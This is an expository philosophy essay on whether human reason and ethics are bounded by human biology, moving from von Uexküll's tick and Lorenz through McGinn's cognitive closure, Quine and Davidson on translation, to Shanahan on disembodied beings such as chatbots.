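# Whether human reason and ethics are limited by human biology, and how far other minds could understand them

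## What it means to say that reason belongs to a species

The claim that reason belongs to a species means that human reason is the faculty of one species, with its own history and limits, like the human hand or eye, and that other animals, extraterrestrials or machines might find parts of it foreign. People ordinarily treat reasoning instead as a way of finding out how things are, open to anyone who does it properly. The dispute covers moral reasoning as well as mathematics and science. Philosophers have argued over versions of it since Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), and biologists took it up in the first half of the twentieth century, when some began to ask how the world appears to other animals.

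One of those biologists, the Estonian-German Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), worked from scenes much like this one. A woman walks her dog past a bush at the edge of a meadow. She sees green leaves, yellow flowers and a path. A bee can find the same flowers by ultraviolet markings that humans can't see, but its eye has far fewer visual elements than hers, so it sees everything else in less detail. A blind and deaf female tick sits on a twig of the bush, which she climbed using her skin's sensitivity to light. *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (von Uexküll, 1934) describes how she drops when she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and climbs back up. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, bores in and drinks. When experimenters offered ticks other liquids behind an artificial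 membrane, the ticks drank anything of the right temperature. To the tick, then, the dog is the smell of an acid, followed by warmth and bare skin.

Each of these creatures has what von Uexküll called an *Umwelt*, the world as its species can perceive it and act in it. He pictured it as a soap bubble around every animal in the meadow. In a later translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, von Uexküll (1934) adds that an animal's Umwelt is a piece cut out of its surroundings, and that these surroundings are themselves only the human Umwelt. So anyone who lists the tick's three signals also does so from inside a bubble, using concepts of acid and temperature that humans worked out. Von Uexküll went further and called the belief in a single world containing all living things an illusion. The meadow example does not require that conclusion, since the tick drops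 onto the same dog that the woman has on a lead, and a human found out what the tick responds to.

The question is how far reason resembles the tick's three signals. A species may be limited in what it can perceive, conceive or care about, and one limit need not bring the others. Humans cannot see ultraviolet markings, but a suitable camera makes them visible without requiring a new way of thinking. *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), by the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, gives an example of a limit on conceiving. A water shrew learns its routes by rote, sniffing and feeling its way, until it runs them fast and smoothly, including every accidental detour. Where a route loops back close to itself, the shrew does not notice the short cut because it lacks the necessary overview of space. A rat has more of this overview and soon finds the short cut.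 Lorenz adds that a greylag goose could find it too but keeps to the old route out of habit. The goose and the shrew behave alike, though only the shrew lacks the idea. Anyone who infers a limit on thought from what an animal, an alien or a machine fails to do must first rule out that, like the goose, it is capable of the thought but does not act on it.

### Grades of translation

The question of whether other minds could understand us has more than two possible answers. The best case is full translation, in which one mind's statement can be expressed in another's concepts with nothing lost. For example, "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" becomes "water boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit", and anyone can convert it back. Paraphrase with loss keeps the gist but drops some distinctions. Swedish has one word for a mother's brother, *morbror*, and another for a father's brother, *farbror*, so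 a translator who writes "uncle" for both omits which side of the family he is on. She could add "on the mother's side", but leaves it out for brevity. The loss would be worse in a language that had no way to draw the distinction.

A learnable concept is one that a mind lacks at first but can acquire through teaching or practice. A small child who counts apples does not understand "minus three", but a few years later can easily subtract five from two. Philosophers use the term "cognitive closure" for cases where no amount of teaching could enable a mind to understand a certain property or theory.

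A lower grade of understanding is designation without interpretation, in which an observer can locate another mind's concept and predict its effects but cannot say what it means. Von Uexküll openly stops at this grade in his work on the tick. He notes that butyric acid is a signal for the tick but declines to ask how it smells to her.

At the lowest level of understanding, one party fails to recognise that the other is a mind at all. In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer S. G. Djorgovski (2025) compares humans faced with very advanced alien technology to a group of primates in Africa with a passenger jet flying overhead. He suggests this as one possible reason why nobody has found such technology. People also make the opposite mistake and see signs of a mind where there is none. Djorgovski recalls that Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all believed they had picked up radio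 signals from Mars. Marconi even thought he heard the letter M in Morse code, though at frequencies that cannot pass through the Earth's ionosphere.

How well one mind's thinking can be translated into another's terms depends on which two minds are involved and on the direction of translation. A human can say a good deal about what moves a tick, but a tick can't do the same for a human. Lorenz thought this asymmetry went deep, and that human beings can basically comprehend only the simpler precursors of their own forms of perception and thought.

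The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem built two books on these difficulties. In *Solaris* (1961), an ocean that covers a whole planet produces enormous structures and living phantoms, which an entire science devoted to the ocean can name but never interpret. In *Golem XIV* (1981), a supercomputer lectures to human audiences in their own language, but the lectures still fail. Golem complains that his listeners cannot climb up to him and that he loses what he had to report when he descends to their language. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the English volume that contains the lectures, he also compares himself to a man explaining his own structure to an amoeba, for whom it would not be enough to call himself a federation of eight billion amoebas. Even with a common language, one mind might be able to give another only a poor paraphrase of its thoughts.

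Both books are fiction and give no evidence that such minds are possible. A human wrote both sides of the conversation, and readers can follow Golem's speeches about the limits of human understanding. Lem said that Golem's opinions were mostly his own, put more emphatically, and that readers should take the story of Golem's parting from humanity with tongue in cheek. Djorgovski finds that almost all imagined aliens are projections of earthly life and human history. He counts Lem among the few writers who tried to get beyond that, though a novelist can do little more than try.

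### Understanding a reason and sharing it

Suppose that translation succeeds and another mind grasps exactly what someone means. It may still be unmoved. A family keeps a religious fast, and their neighbour, who has a different faith, knows what the fast commemorates, which foods it rules out and why breaking it would feel like a betrayal. She could explain all this to a stranger, and then she goes in and has lunch. She understands the family's reason, in the sense that she grasps what they count as a reason and why. She does not share it, because she does not accept the same consideration as a reason for herself. Lem's Golem takes this position towards human feeling as a whole. He describes love as one of the holds by which evolution keeps a rein on creatures that are approaching intelligence, and says that, knowing this, he neither has love nor wants it. (This is one of the points on which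 Lem disowned his character.)

Whether a reason is valid for someone is a separate question from whether he understands it. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that smoking will probably kill him, and the patient understands but does not care. Some philosophers hold that he has a reason to stop regardless of how he feels. Others hold that a consideration can be a reason for him only if it connects with something he wants, or would want on reflection. The patient's understanding and indifference are consistent with both views.

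There are three questions to ask about any piece of human reasoning and any other mind: whether that mind could understand it, whether it would accept it, and whether it is valid for that mind. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. An intelligent machine might be indifferent to human suffering and still understand why people object to it. Something does not become false, even "for" a particular creature, because that creature cannot grasp it. The short cut exists, for example, even though the shrew runs its detour. Agreement between two species does not prove that they are right, since they could share a mistake.

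### Where reason came from and whether it is valid

Human reasoning evolved, but this alone does not make it parochial, as many people feel it does. Lem's Golem expresses that feeling, saying that the discovery that ethics originated in the random chemistry of nucleic acids is a shock to ethics, whose independence can survive only if the discovery is ignored. A thermometer made in one town can give the right temperature in another, and its place of manufacture doesn't show whether it is accurate. To get from "this belief has an evolutionary origin" to "there is no reason to think it true", one needs a further premise, roughly that evolution would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. An argument that supplies such a premise is called an evolutionary debunking argument. How good the premise is depends on the belief. It clearly fails for beliefs about where a cliff edge is, because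 mistakes about that killed some of those who made them. This reasoning neither supports nor undermines the premise for beliefs about subatomic particles or duty.

The reassuring inference is also flawed. Natural selection preserves whatever works well enough for a species at the scale and in the places where it lives, and that need not be true everywhere.

Kant argued that human reason has limits long before Darwin. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he claimed that space and time are forms that human sensibility brings to experience, and that concepts such as cause and substance, his "categories", order whatever appears in them. These forms and categories are a priori, meaning that they make experience possible and do not derive from it. He concluded that people can know nothing of things as they are in themselves. Human knowledge therefore has a human form, and Kant left open whether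 other thinking beings perceive in space and time. He took the opposite view of morality, arguing in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a moral law must bind every rational being, human or otherwise, because it rests on reason and not on the particular constitution of human nature.

Lorenz asked of Kant's a priori what a zoologist asks of any organ: what it is for, where it came from and what natural causes produce it. Unlike von Uexküll, who had rejected Darwinism, Lorenz built on it. He argued that the forms of human perception and thought precede anything the individual experiences but result from the species' long interaction with the world, just as a foal's hoof suits the steppe before the foal is born and a fish's fin suits the water before the fish hatches. He called these forms "inherited working hypotheses". The properties of water determined the shape of fins,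 rather than the reverse, in fishes, reptiles, birds, mammals and cephalopods, which all evolved them independently.

Lorenz said this account both raises and shakes confidence in the laws of reason. An organ that has helped a species survive for ages must correspond to something real, but only as finely as survival required. He compared this correspondence to the dots of a newspaper photograph, which give a fair picture at arm's length but break up under a magnifying glass. He thought atomic physics had shown a similar breakdown in our ideas of space, causality and substance. For the same reason, he rejected the claim that every imaginable rational being, even an angel, must obey the same laws of thought. He attributed this claim to Kant and called it an anthropocentric presumption. The charge is fairer against Kant's view of the laws of thought than against his view of space and time, where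 Kant was more careful than Lorenz allowed.

Lorenz's boldest example is arithmetic. He imagines a rational being that does not count but grasps quantity directly as intensity, the way one might judge how much water a rubber balloon holds from the tension of its skin. Such a being might calculate curves at once, while human mathematicians have to go through calculus, but it could not grasp that two times two is four. Having no concept of the number one, it would object that the equation is wrong because no two rams or atoms are ever equal. Lorenz says it would be as correct within its own system as humans are in theirs.

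That last step treats two of the earlier questions as one. The being fails to understand the equation because it lacks the concept of a unit. Its objection is about rams, which are not the subject of the equation. Lorenz says that pure arithmetic is exact only because it is empty, and compares it to a dredger counting its own empty shovels. It is also unclear whether the example is coherent, because a mind that objects that no two rams are equal must be able to tell one ram from another, which is most of what counting requires.

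A Kantian will make the more general objection that we can inspect a hoof and the ground separately and see that they fit, but we can't compare human thought with things in themselves in this way. Lorenz answers by comparing species. When animals with very different nervous systems cope with the same regularities by different means, they are like independent witnesses whose accounts broadly agree, which gives us reason to trust those accounts more. This answer is reasonable, but the animals are less independent than he needs, because all those he could examine share ancestors and a planet, and a human always interprets the evidence. It is also unclear how the argument would apply to Kant's moral law, since philosophers disagree about whether there is anything for a moral conviction to fit, as a hoof fits the ground.

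## Arguments that some truths lie beyond human concepts

Several philosophers have argued that some truths may hold even though no human mind could form the concepts needed to state them, just as Lorenz's water shrew cannot conceive of the short cut. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel approached the idea through bats, which perceive the world in a way people cannot.

### Bats and permanent nine-year-olds

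In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel proposed that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like, for that creature, to be that creature. Most bats navigate by making high-pitched cries and listening to the echoes. Bats are mammals, and few people doubt that they have experiences, so there is presumably something it is like for a bat to locate a moth by its echo. A person who tries to imagine this can picture hanging by their feet in an attic and catching insects in their mouth at dusk. But this tells them only what it would be like for them to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat, because they can draw only on their own experience.

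Nagel concluded that there are facts beyond the reach of human concepts, such as what it is like to be a bat. He imagined Martians trying and failing to work out what it is like to be human. They might decide that there was nothing definite to find out, but we know they would be wrong, and we would make the same mistake if we said this of bats.

The argument covers only facts about experience. A zoologist can measure the pitch of a bat's cries, find the nerve cells that respond to the echoes and work out how small a moth the bat can detect. This is designation without interpretation, the same level of understanding that von Uexküll reached with his tick, and it leaves out the bat's experience. The argument does not yet show that any theories or proofs lie beyond human concepts.

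Nagel made a more general case in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose mental age stays at nine. They know a good deal about the world but cannot understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If we did not exist, those truths would still hold, though nobody could conceive of them. A philosopher among the nine-year-olds who claimed that nothing exists beyond what his people could understand would be wrong. Nagel then imagined higher beings who could understand things we cannot, just as we understand things the nine-year-olds cannot. Even if there are no such beings, the things they would understand may exist. He aimed this argument at anyone who ties reality to what people can conceive, including Donald Davidson. He did not think it made logic merely a feature of human thought, a view he attacked in *The Last Word* (1997).

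Nagel's example depends heavily on the word "permanent". An ordinary nine-year-old could learn relativity after ten more years of schooling, so Nagel has to stipulate that his people talk and count as we do but can never get much further. Individual people do seem to reach limits in mathematics. Most of the later dispute is about whether a whole species with language could reach one, however much time and help its members had.

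### The argument from other species

The British philosopher Colin McGinn named and defined cognitive closure. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind M as cognitively closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". M is closed to a theory when the same procedures cannot extend to understanding it. Closure is therefore relative to a type of mind. *Problems in Philosophy* (McGinn, 1993) adds that two species could each find easy what the other finds impossible.

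McGinn's argument starts from the senses. Every species perceives some properties and misses others, and the ones it misses, such as ultraviolet light for humans, are still real. Minds are biological products, as bodies are, so the power to form concepts should also vary between species. A monkey can think about things that a rat can't, and humans can think about electrons, which a monkey presumably never will. McGinn concludes that people should not expect their concepts to cover everything.

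McGinn accepts that a limit on the senses does not automatically limit thought, since physicists have a theory of electrons although nobody can see one. Perception would fix the limits of thought only in what he calls a Humean mind, after David Hume, in which every idea copies some sense impression. Such a mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder as it gets hotter, but could never find out why, because the explanation involves molecules, which it could not perceive. Humans can form concepts of things they cannot perceive, but McGinn argues that human concept formation must still follow some principles, and that it would take an argument to show that these principles can reach every truth.

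Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares McGinn's reasoning from a likeness between species to that of Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Reid thought that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they get light from the sun and have moons. Such reasoning can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously, and Demircioglu claims no more for it than that.

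Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky, on whom McGinn draws, argued from the structure of the human mind, without relying on comparisons with animals. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) sets out their reasoning step by step. Fodor observed that only something with internal structure can learn or have beliefs, which is why a brick can do neither. He argued that any structure psychologists find in the mind will favour some beliefs and rule out others, so some thoughts will be unthinkable for us, and some of those may be true. Fodor also held that every basic concept is innate, even that of a proton, and that people get further concepts only by combining basic ones. He saw no guarantee that these concepts are enough for a true science.

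Chomsky argued by analogy with language. He held that children learn grammar from limited evidence because an innate faculty favours certain grammars, and that the same faculty prevents them from learning other possible languages from such limited evidence. He supposed that people have a comparable faculty for forming scientific theories. He called questions within that faculty's range problems and questions outside it mysteries. The mechanism of heredity was a problem in this sense even before anyone knew about DNA, because people were able to solve it. Chomsky did not think anyone could draw a sharp line between mysteries and unsolved problems.

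Experiments on infants provide good evidence for the built-in structure. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, cites work by the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon, who found that infants three to eight months old looked longer at physically impossible events, such as one object passing through another, than at possible ones. Infants that young can barely handle objects, so they could hardly have learned what to expect by doing so. But a built-in expectation need not prevent people from discovering that it is wrong. People also expect solid objects to be solid all the way through, and physicists still found out that they are mostly empty space. McGinn similarly distinguishes bias from closure, and compares the mind to a Swiss army knife. A blade made for one job can sometimes do another, and a task is beyond the knife only when no blade can do it.

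### Consciousness as a candidate

McGinn thinks explaining consciousness is a task of that sort. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why its activity comes with experience, but he argues that people cannot form a concept of this property. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. The senses show the brain as an object in space, and McGinn invites readers to imagine a perceptible feature of it that would explain experience, expecting them to fail.

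The remaining option is to infer something unobserved. McGinn says that people form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe. They think of a molecule, for example, as a very small object of a familiar sort. So when they theorize from physical data about the brain, they will arrive only at more physical things of the same sort. The missing property need not be complicated, and a bigger brain would not help someone find it if she still formed her concepts from perception and introspection. McGinn takes some comfort in this view because, if he is right, consciousness is no miracle and its true explanation is as ordinary as that of how the liver produces bile.

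He leaves open whether the closure is absolute, meaning no possible mind could find the explanation, or relative, as arithmetic is closed to armadillos but not to us. A mind that thought about brains the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might find the problem easy.

The step about inference is the weakest. Physicists have introduced concepts that fit no familiar object, such as the spin of an electron, which behaves in some ways like rotation although nothing is rotating. A theory of consciousness also need not explain only brain data. Researchers can ask people what they are experiencing while measuring their brains, then look for a theory that explains both the reports and the measurements. McGinn shows at most that introspection and perception each fail when used alone. He grants that the long history of failure is only suggestive, and people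 may, like Lorenz's goose, be held back only by habit.

### Whether anyone who can ask a question can understand its answer

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel think the comparison with animals is a poor one because people are puzzled by consciousness and write books about it, while monkeys are not puzzled by electrons.

Dennett's version, which Demircioglu quotes, uses the Library of Babel, an imaginary library in a story by Jorge Luis Borges that holds every possible book. One of its books must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of consciousness in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. Dennett asks why people couldn't understand this book if they can in principle understand every sentence in it. One reply is that the best such statement may still be a bad one, just as the best account of trigonometry in a three-year-old's vocabulary may be very poor. A reader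 can also follow every line of a long proof and still not see why the conclusion follows.

Kriegel's argument, which Bevandić (2017) sets out in full in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, is more rigorous. Rats do not grasp trigonometry, but they are not puzzled by it either, because they would first have to understand some of it. Someone who understands the question "What is John's weight?" may not know the answer, but knows that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and that "yes" is not. Logicians identify a question by the set of its possible answers. So a person who could not conceive of any possible solution to the problem of consciousness would not fully understand the problem, and McGinn cannot hold both that we understand it and that its solution is closed to us.

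Kriegel's argument works well for questions about weight, where all the answers have one familiar form, but less well for questions about how something is possible. In his 1993 book, McGinn imagines thinkers who can conceive of gaps between objects but not of gaps inside them. They can ask how an object can be compressed, and they know what they want explained, but they can't grasp the answer, which is that the object's parts have spaces between them. If such thinkers are possible, Kriegel is wrong. But they are odder than McGinn allows. They could watch a flock of starlings that looks solid from far off and see that it is full of gaps as it gets closer. It is hard to see what, other than McGinn's stipulation, would permanently stop them from applying the same idea to a sponge.

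Demircioglu offers another defense of the comparison with animals, by asking why animals cannot grasp some things. Sometimes the reason is that they lack language. In Dennett's example, a hippopotamus cannot think that it is Tuesday, but perhaps one that could talk would have no difficulty. Demircioglu calls closure linguistic when grasping a property requires understanding questions about it. Other limits do not depend on language. Dogs cannot tell red from green as most people can, and teaching a dog to talk would not show it what red looks like. If animals are closed to some things in this non-linguistic way, people may be too, however well they ask questions. A bat's experience may be an example for humans, since those who think we can never know what it is like also think that we understand the question. Dennett would deny that even this is closed to us in principle. Demircioglu returned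 to the dispute in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017), where he also rejects Kriegel's direct argument against McGinn.

Demircioglu's reply leaves open the possibility that a species with language could still be cognitively closed to some properties. It gives less support to McGinn's own example. A creature has to experience the look of red or the feel of sonar to grasp it, but the property McGinn has in mind belongs to a scientific theory, and people can at least write theories down. Demircioglu himself finds it unclear which kind of closure McGinn means.

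Kriegel accepts that an evolved mind will be ignorant of some things in principle, and his argument applies only where somebody has understood a question. In *Interrogative Closure*, a later piece on his website, McGinn suggests that there may be questions people cannot even ask because they lack the concepts. People would be as untroubled by not knowing the answers to those questions as Kriegel's rats are by what they are missing.

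### Having a true theory and finding it intelligible

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish two limits on human understanding. People are representationally closed to a property if they can never produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. Neither limit implies the other. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is quite easy to grasp but false. Vlerick and Boudry think a theory could also be true and in our possession, yet impossible to grasp intuitively. For example, a physicist might write down true equations that no human can make intuitive sense of, and they argue that she would not be closed to what the equations describe.

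Vlerick and Boudry take quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms, as their example. It allows a particle to be in a superposition of two locations, which people often loosely describe as being in two places at once. No one can picture that, but a physicist can write down the particle's state, use the Schrödinger equation to calculate how it changes, work out the probability of finding the particle in either place, and check the results against measurements. If the theory is right in broad outline, she has represented a property that she may never grasp intuitively. According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn overlooks this possibility when he infers from the bewilderment bizarre theories cause that the true theory is out of reach.

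That is fair to the passages they quote from his 1993 book, but less fair to the 1989 article, where he also argues about how people form theoretical concepts, regardless of what it feels like to have them.

Quantum mechanics is also a weaker example than it seems, because physicists agree on how to calculate with superpositions but still disagree about what a superposition is. Arguably, they have a rule that predicts measurements but lack the truth about what lies behind them. On that view, physics has reached only designation without interpretation here, and McGinn could reply that his definition requires more. He does not press this argument himself, and he remarks in a note that the stranger parts of quantum theory may lie just within what people can understand.

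### What instruments, notation and other people add

Vlerick thinks that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn all make the same mistake, because they ask what an unaided human brain could conceive and then draw conclusions about science, which no unaided brain has ever done. McGinn once wrote that people walk easily and swim with effort but shouldn't even attempt to fly, and Vlerick answers that people fly in aeroplanes. With pencil and paper, a ten-year-old who is reasonably good at mathematics can solve problems that would defeat an adult without them. A chemist can detect acidity with litmus paper although she has no sense organ for it. Scientists also divide the work among themselves and build on what earlier generations left them.

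Vlerick's best example is relativity. People naturally think of space and time as separate and absolute, and a philosopher before Einstein could have argued that no human mind could think of them otherwise. Einstein was able to do so by using mathematics that others had developed, which changed how he could reason as well as how much he could calculate.

These aids differ in how much understanding they give. A chemist who has a theory of acids knows what litmus paper is responding to. Vlerick also mentions a colour-blind man who learns from his wife which things are red. He can then sort red objects from the rest, but he still does not know what red looks like. A bat detector lowers the pitch of a bat's cries until people can hear them as clicks, but it does not answer Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat.

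Vlerick has a second objection, which applies even to a brain without tools. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses a pair of coordinates, and the other zooms in through smaller and smaller frames. Each may be unable to use the other's method, but both can pick out the same point as precisely as they like. So people could have only some of the possible ways of representing the world and still be able to represent all of it. The example works because Vlerick chose two systems that can represent the same points. A creature that could subdivide its frames only three times could locate points only roughly. Vlerick accepts that people may have a similar limit, and denies only that it follows from their having a particular biology.

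McGinn has restated his view several times since. In *Brain Specialization and Cognitive Closure*, he asks how two cerebral hemispheres, each of them limited, could combine into something unlimited. Limited parts can yield an unlimited product, as twenty-six letters yield any number of books. But an unlimited product need not be complete, just as the endless series of even numbers never includes seven. The same point applies to McGinn's critics. *The end of inquiry?* argues that people can keep combining their ways of extending the mind, and concludes that there is no good reason to suspect an outer limit to human comprehension, but people might keep combining these methods forever and still miss something.

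In *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), McGinn calls knowledge a matter of biological luck. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he proposes a law of biology that every organism can know some things and is cut off from others, because evolution favors only capacities that help it survive. He thinks an all-knowing animal is logically possible but would take too many resources to build. His examples include narrow attention, a short memory and the lack of eyes in the back of the head. These are poor examples of closure as he defined it in 1989, since a person can turn round or write things down. He also concedes that useful faculties bring by-products, and that people know many things they do not need for survival. These presumably include most of physics and mathematics, and we cannot tell how far such by-products extend from the resources needed to build a brain.

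None of these objections rules closure out, and Vlerick and Boudry say in a note that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything. But no one has identified a particular truth and shown that people can never reach it. The bat's experience comes closest, for those who accept that there is a further fact about it. By Vlerick's standard, a scientific theory is closed to us only if no possible instrument, notation or collaboration could make up for the brain's limits, and no one can survey tools that do not exist yet. If extraterrestrials, or a neural network with concepts that people lack, kept making correct predictions that no human theory could match, we would have reason to think that they had grasped something we had missed. We still could not tell whether it was closed to us or we just needed more time to learn it.

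## Arguments that valid reasoning is not tied to a species

Some philosophers argue that no mind could be completely foreign to ours. For example, if an alien kept making correct predictions from a theory we could not follow, we would at least have recognised its statements as predictions. Others argue that the rules of valid inference hold for every thinker, whatever its biology. One such rule is modus ponens, by which one may infer Q from "if P, then Q" and "P". From "if the tide is in, the causeway is under water" and "the tide is in", it follows that the causeway is under water. It is hard to imagine a mind for which this conclusion would not follow, but perhaps easier to imagine one that never reasons in this way.

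### Two dictionaries for one language

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked in *Word and Object* (1960) how a linguist could translate a language without the help of an interpreter or a related language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in other situations and recognise "yes" and "no". She can't rely on gestures, because these differ between peoples. Suppose the speaker answers her questions with "evet" or "yok". She repeats some of his remarks back to him, and if he mostly responds with "evet", it probably means "yes".

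After testing the speaker's answers on enough rabbits, the linguist finds that whatever prompts him to say yes to "Gavagai?" would prompt her to say yes to "Rabbit?", and that the same holds for no. Quine says that the two sentences then have the same stimulus meaning. He defines a sentence's stimulus meaning, for one speaker at one time, as the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, paired with the class that would prompt him to dissent. Stimulations are things like patterns of light reaching the eye, not the rabbits themselves, because a good fake rabbit would get the same answer.

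But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit. A second linguist could translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part", and every answer so far would fit. The first linguist might try to prove him wrong by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine thought this would fail, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, because the test works only if she has translated "is the same as" correctly, and the second linguist can translate that phrase differently too.

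| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| the phrase the linguist uses for "is the same as" | is the same as | is part of the same rabbit as |
| what "evet" means when she points to ear and foot | this is the same rabbit | these are parts of the same rabbit |

Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the test, while Christopher Hookway argued that some odder dictionary would always pass it. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which dictionary is right, because only the speaker's dispositions to speak could make a translation correct, and these fit both. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation remains open even after someone has settled on a complete theory of nature. Other critics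 find it absurd that a speaker would not know whether he himself means rabbits.

Even if Quine is right, translation is possible. Someone with either dictionary will know when to look for a rabbit and what to fetch when the speaker asks for one. The linguists have more than one translation that works, and they choose between them on practical grounds. Quine says that a linguist who settles on "rabbit" assumes the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit parts. That assumption is safe for another human being but less safe for an extraterrestrial that perceived objects differently, because its answers to "Gavagai?" would not reveal the difference.

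Quine thought a good translation could make people sound only so strange. If a dictionary has them asserting plain contradictions, the dictionary is probably wrong. Suppose a linguist translates some word as "if", then meets speakers who accept that if the tide is in, the causeway is under water, and agree that the tide is in, but deny that the causeway is under water. She would do better to look for another translation. Quine's student Donald Davidson built a much more general argument on this kind of reasoning.

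### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues against the idea that two minds could organise their experience through systems of concepts so different that neither could express anything the other thought.

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, and languages that translate into each other express the same scheme. So a completely alien scheme would need a language that we could not translate at all.
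2. To call it a language, we would need some test for being a language other than our ability to translate it.
3. One proposal is that a language organises the world, or experience. But people can organise only a collection of things. They can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. To pick out the things in the first place, a language would need concepts much like ours.
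4. Another proposal is that a language fits the world, or experience. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
5. We do not understand what it is for sentences in a language to be true apart from translating them. Here Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to state in our own language when each foreign sentence is true. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.
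6. Even partial translation needs a starting point. We can't tell what speakers mean without knowing much of what they believe, and we can't tell what they believe without knowing what they mean. So we have to begin by assuming that they are right, by our lights, about most things.
7. We could therefore never be in a position to judge that other speakers had concepts or beliefs radically different from our own.

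People follow the policy in step 6 every day. Philosophers call it the principle of charity. Davidson imagines a friend who has a clear view of a ketch sailing past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have mistaken one for the other, but it is more likely that he uses the word "yawl" differently. Davidson thinks interpreters have no choice but to be charitable, because without some agreement they could not identify a disagreement.

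Davidson considers a possible counterexample to his argument, in which humans can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but humans can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If she told us so, we would wonder whether we had understood her. But if our translations of Saturnian had worked for years on every other subject, we would have good grounds to believe her about Plutonian too. We could then accept that the Plutonians had a language even though we could not interpret a sentence of it.

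Nagel aimed his story of the permanent nine-year-olds partly at Davidson, whom he accused of making reality depend on what we could understand. How well this reply works depends on how much translation fails. Where it fails completely, Nagel's reply exposes a gap in step 5. Tarski's condition specifies how to state in our own words when a foreign sentence is true, but it does not follow that a sentence nobody can put into our words cannot be true. Davidson needs more than the observation that we could not recognise a language without understanding any of it. He says himself that simply making translation the test of language would settle the matter by fiat. But Nagel's story is not an example of complete failure, because his nine-year-olds can talk to adults about dogs and lunch. Anyone who thinks a wholly untranslatable language is possible still has to explain what would make it a language,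 which Nagel does not do.

Nagel's position is much stronger when translation fails only in part. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally if enough successful translation surrounds the gap. In a parenthesis, he also sets aside cases in which one side can translate the other but not the reverse, which are the cases that matter for cognitive closure. The nine-year-olds could understand enough to know that the adults were speaking a language, and still never understand Maxwell's equations. Davidson concludes only that, when translation partly fails, nothing could force us to decide whether other people differ from us in their concepts or in their beliefs. He does not even claim that all speakers share one scheme, because he thinks that talk of one scheme makes no more sense than talk of several.

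### Wittgenstein's lion and Shanahan's void

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that understanding required agreement in how people live as well as in what they believe. "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," he wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Just before this, he describes travellers who have mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions but still cannot understand its people. Elsewhere in the book, he says that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life, by which he means, roughly, the activities and reactions in which words have a use. For example, creatures that never relied on each other's future behaviour would have no use for the word "promise".

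The remark about the lion is hard to believe as a claim about translation. Lions eat, sleep, guard their cubs and fight their rivals. If a talking lion made the same sound whenever a zebra came to drink, a linguist would have as good a start as she had with "gavagai". And if we could understand nothing the lion said, Davidson would ask why we called it talking. The example of the travellers suggests a better reading, because they can already translate what people say but do not grasp why it matters to them or what they count as a reason for what. The travellers might learn this by living there long enough, without adopting the traditions themselves. It is less clear how much a human could learn by living with lions.

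In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Murray Shanahan (2025) of Imperial College London applies Wittgenstein's method, but not a theory, to unfamiliar, disembodied beings. This method traces philosophical puzzles to words used too far from their ordinary contexts. On this view, a word like "conscious" has its ordinary use among people with bodies who live in a shared world.

Shanahan draws a chart with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. He calls the region for beings that are highly conscious but hardly like humans the "void of inscrutability", and claims that it is empty. He imagines an entity that behaves in ways as complex as a whole human society, but is so inscrutable that we can't even think of a way to meet it in a shared world of objects. He would put this entity next to a brick on the chart, though for a different reason. He thinks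 our concept of consciousness can't be applied to it, so it would be a mistake to say that it might be conscious for all we know.

He places the chatbots of early 2024 at the edge of the void. They use language much as people do, but unlike even a bee, they have no body with which to perceive and act in a world they share with others.

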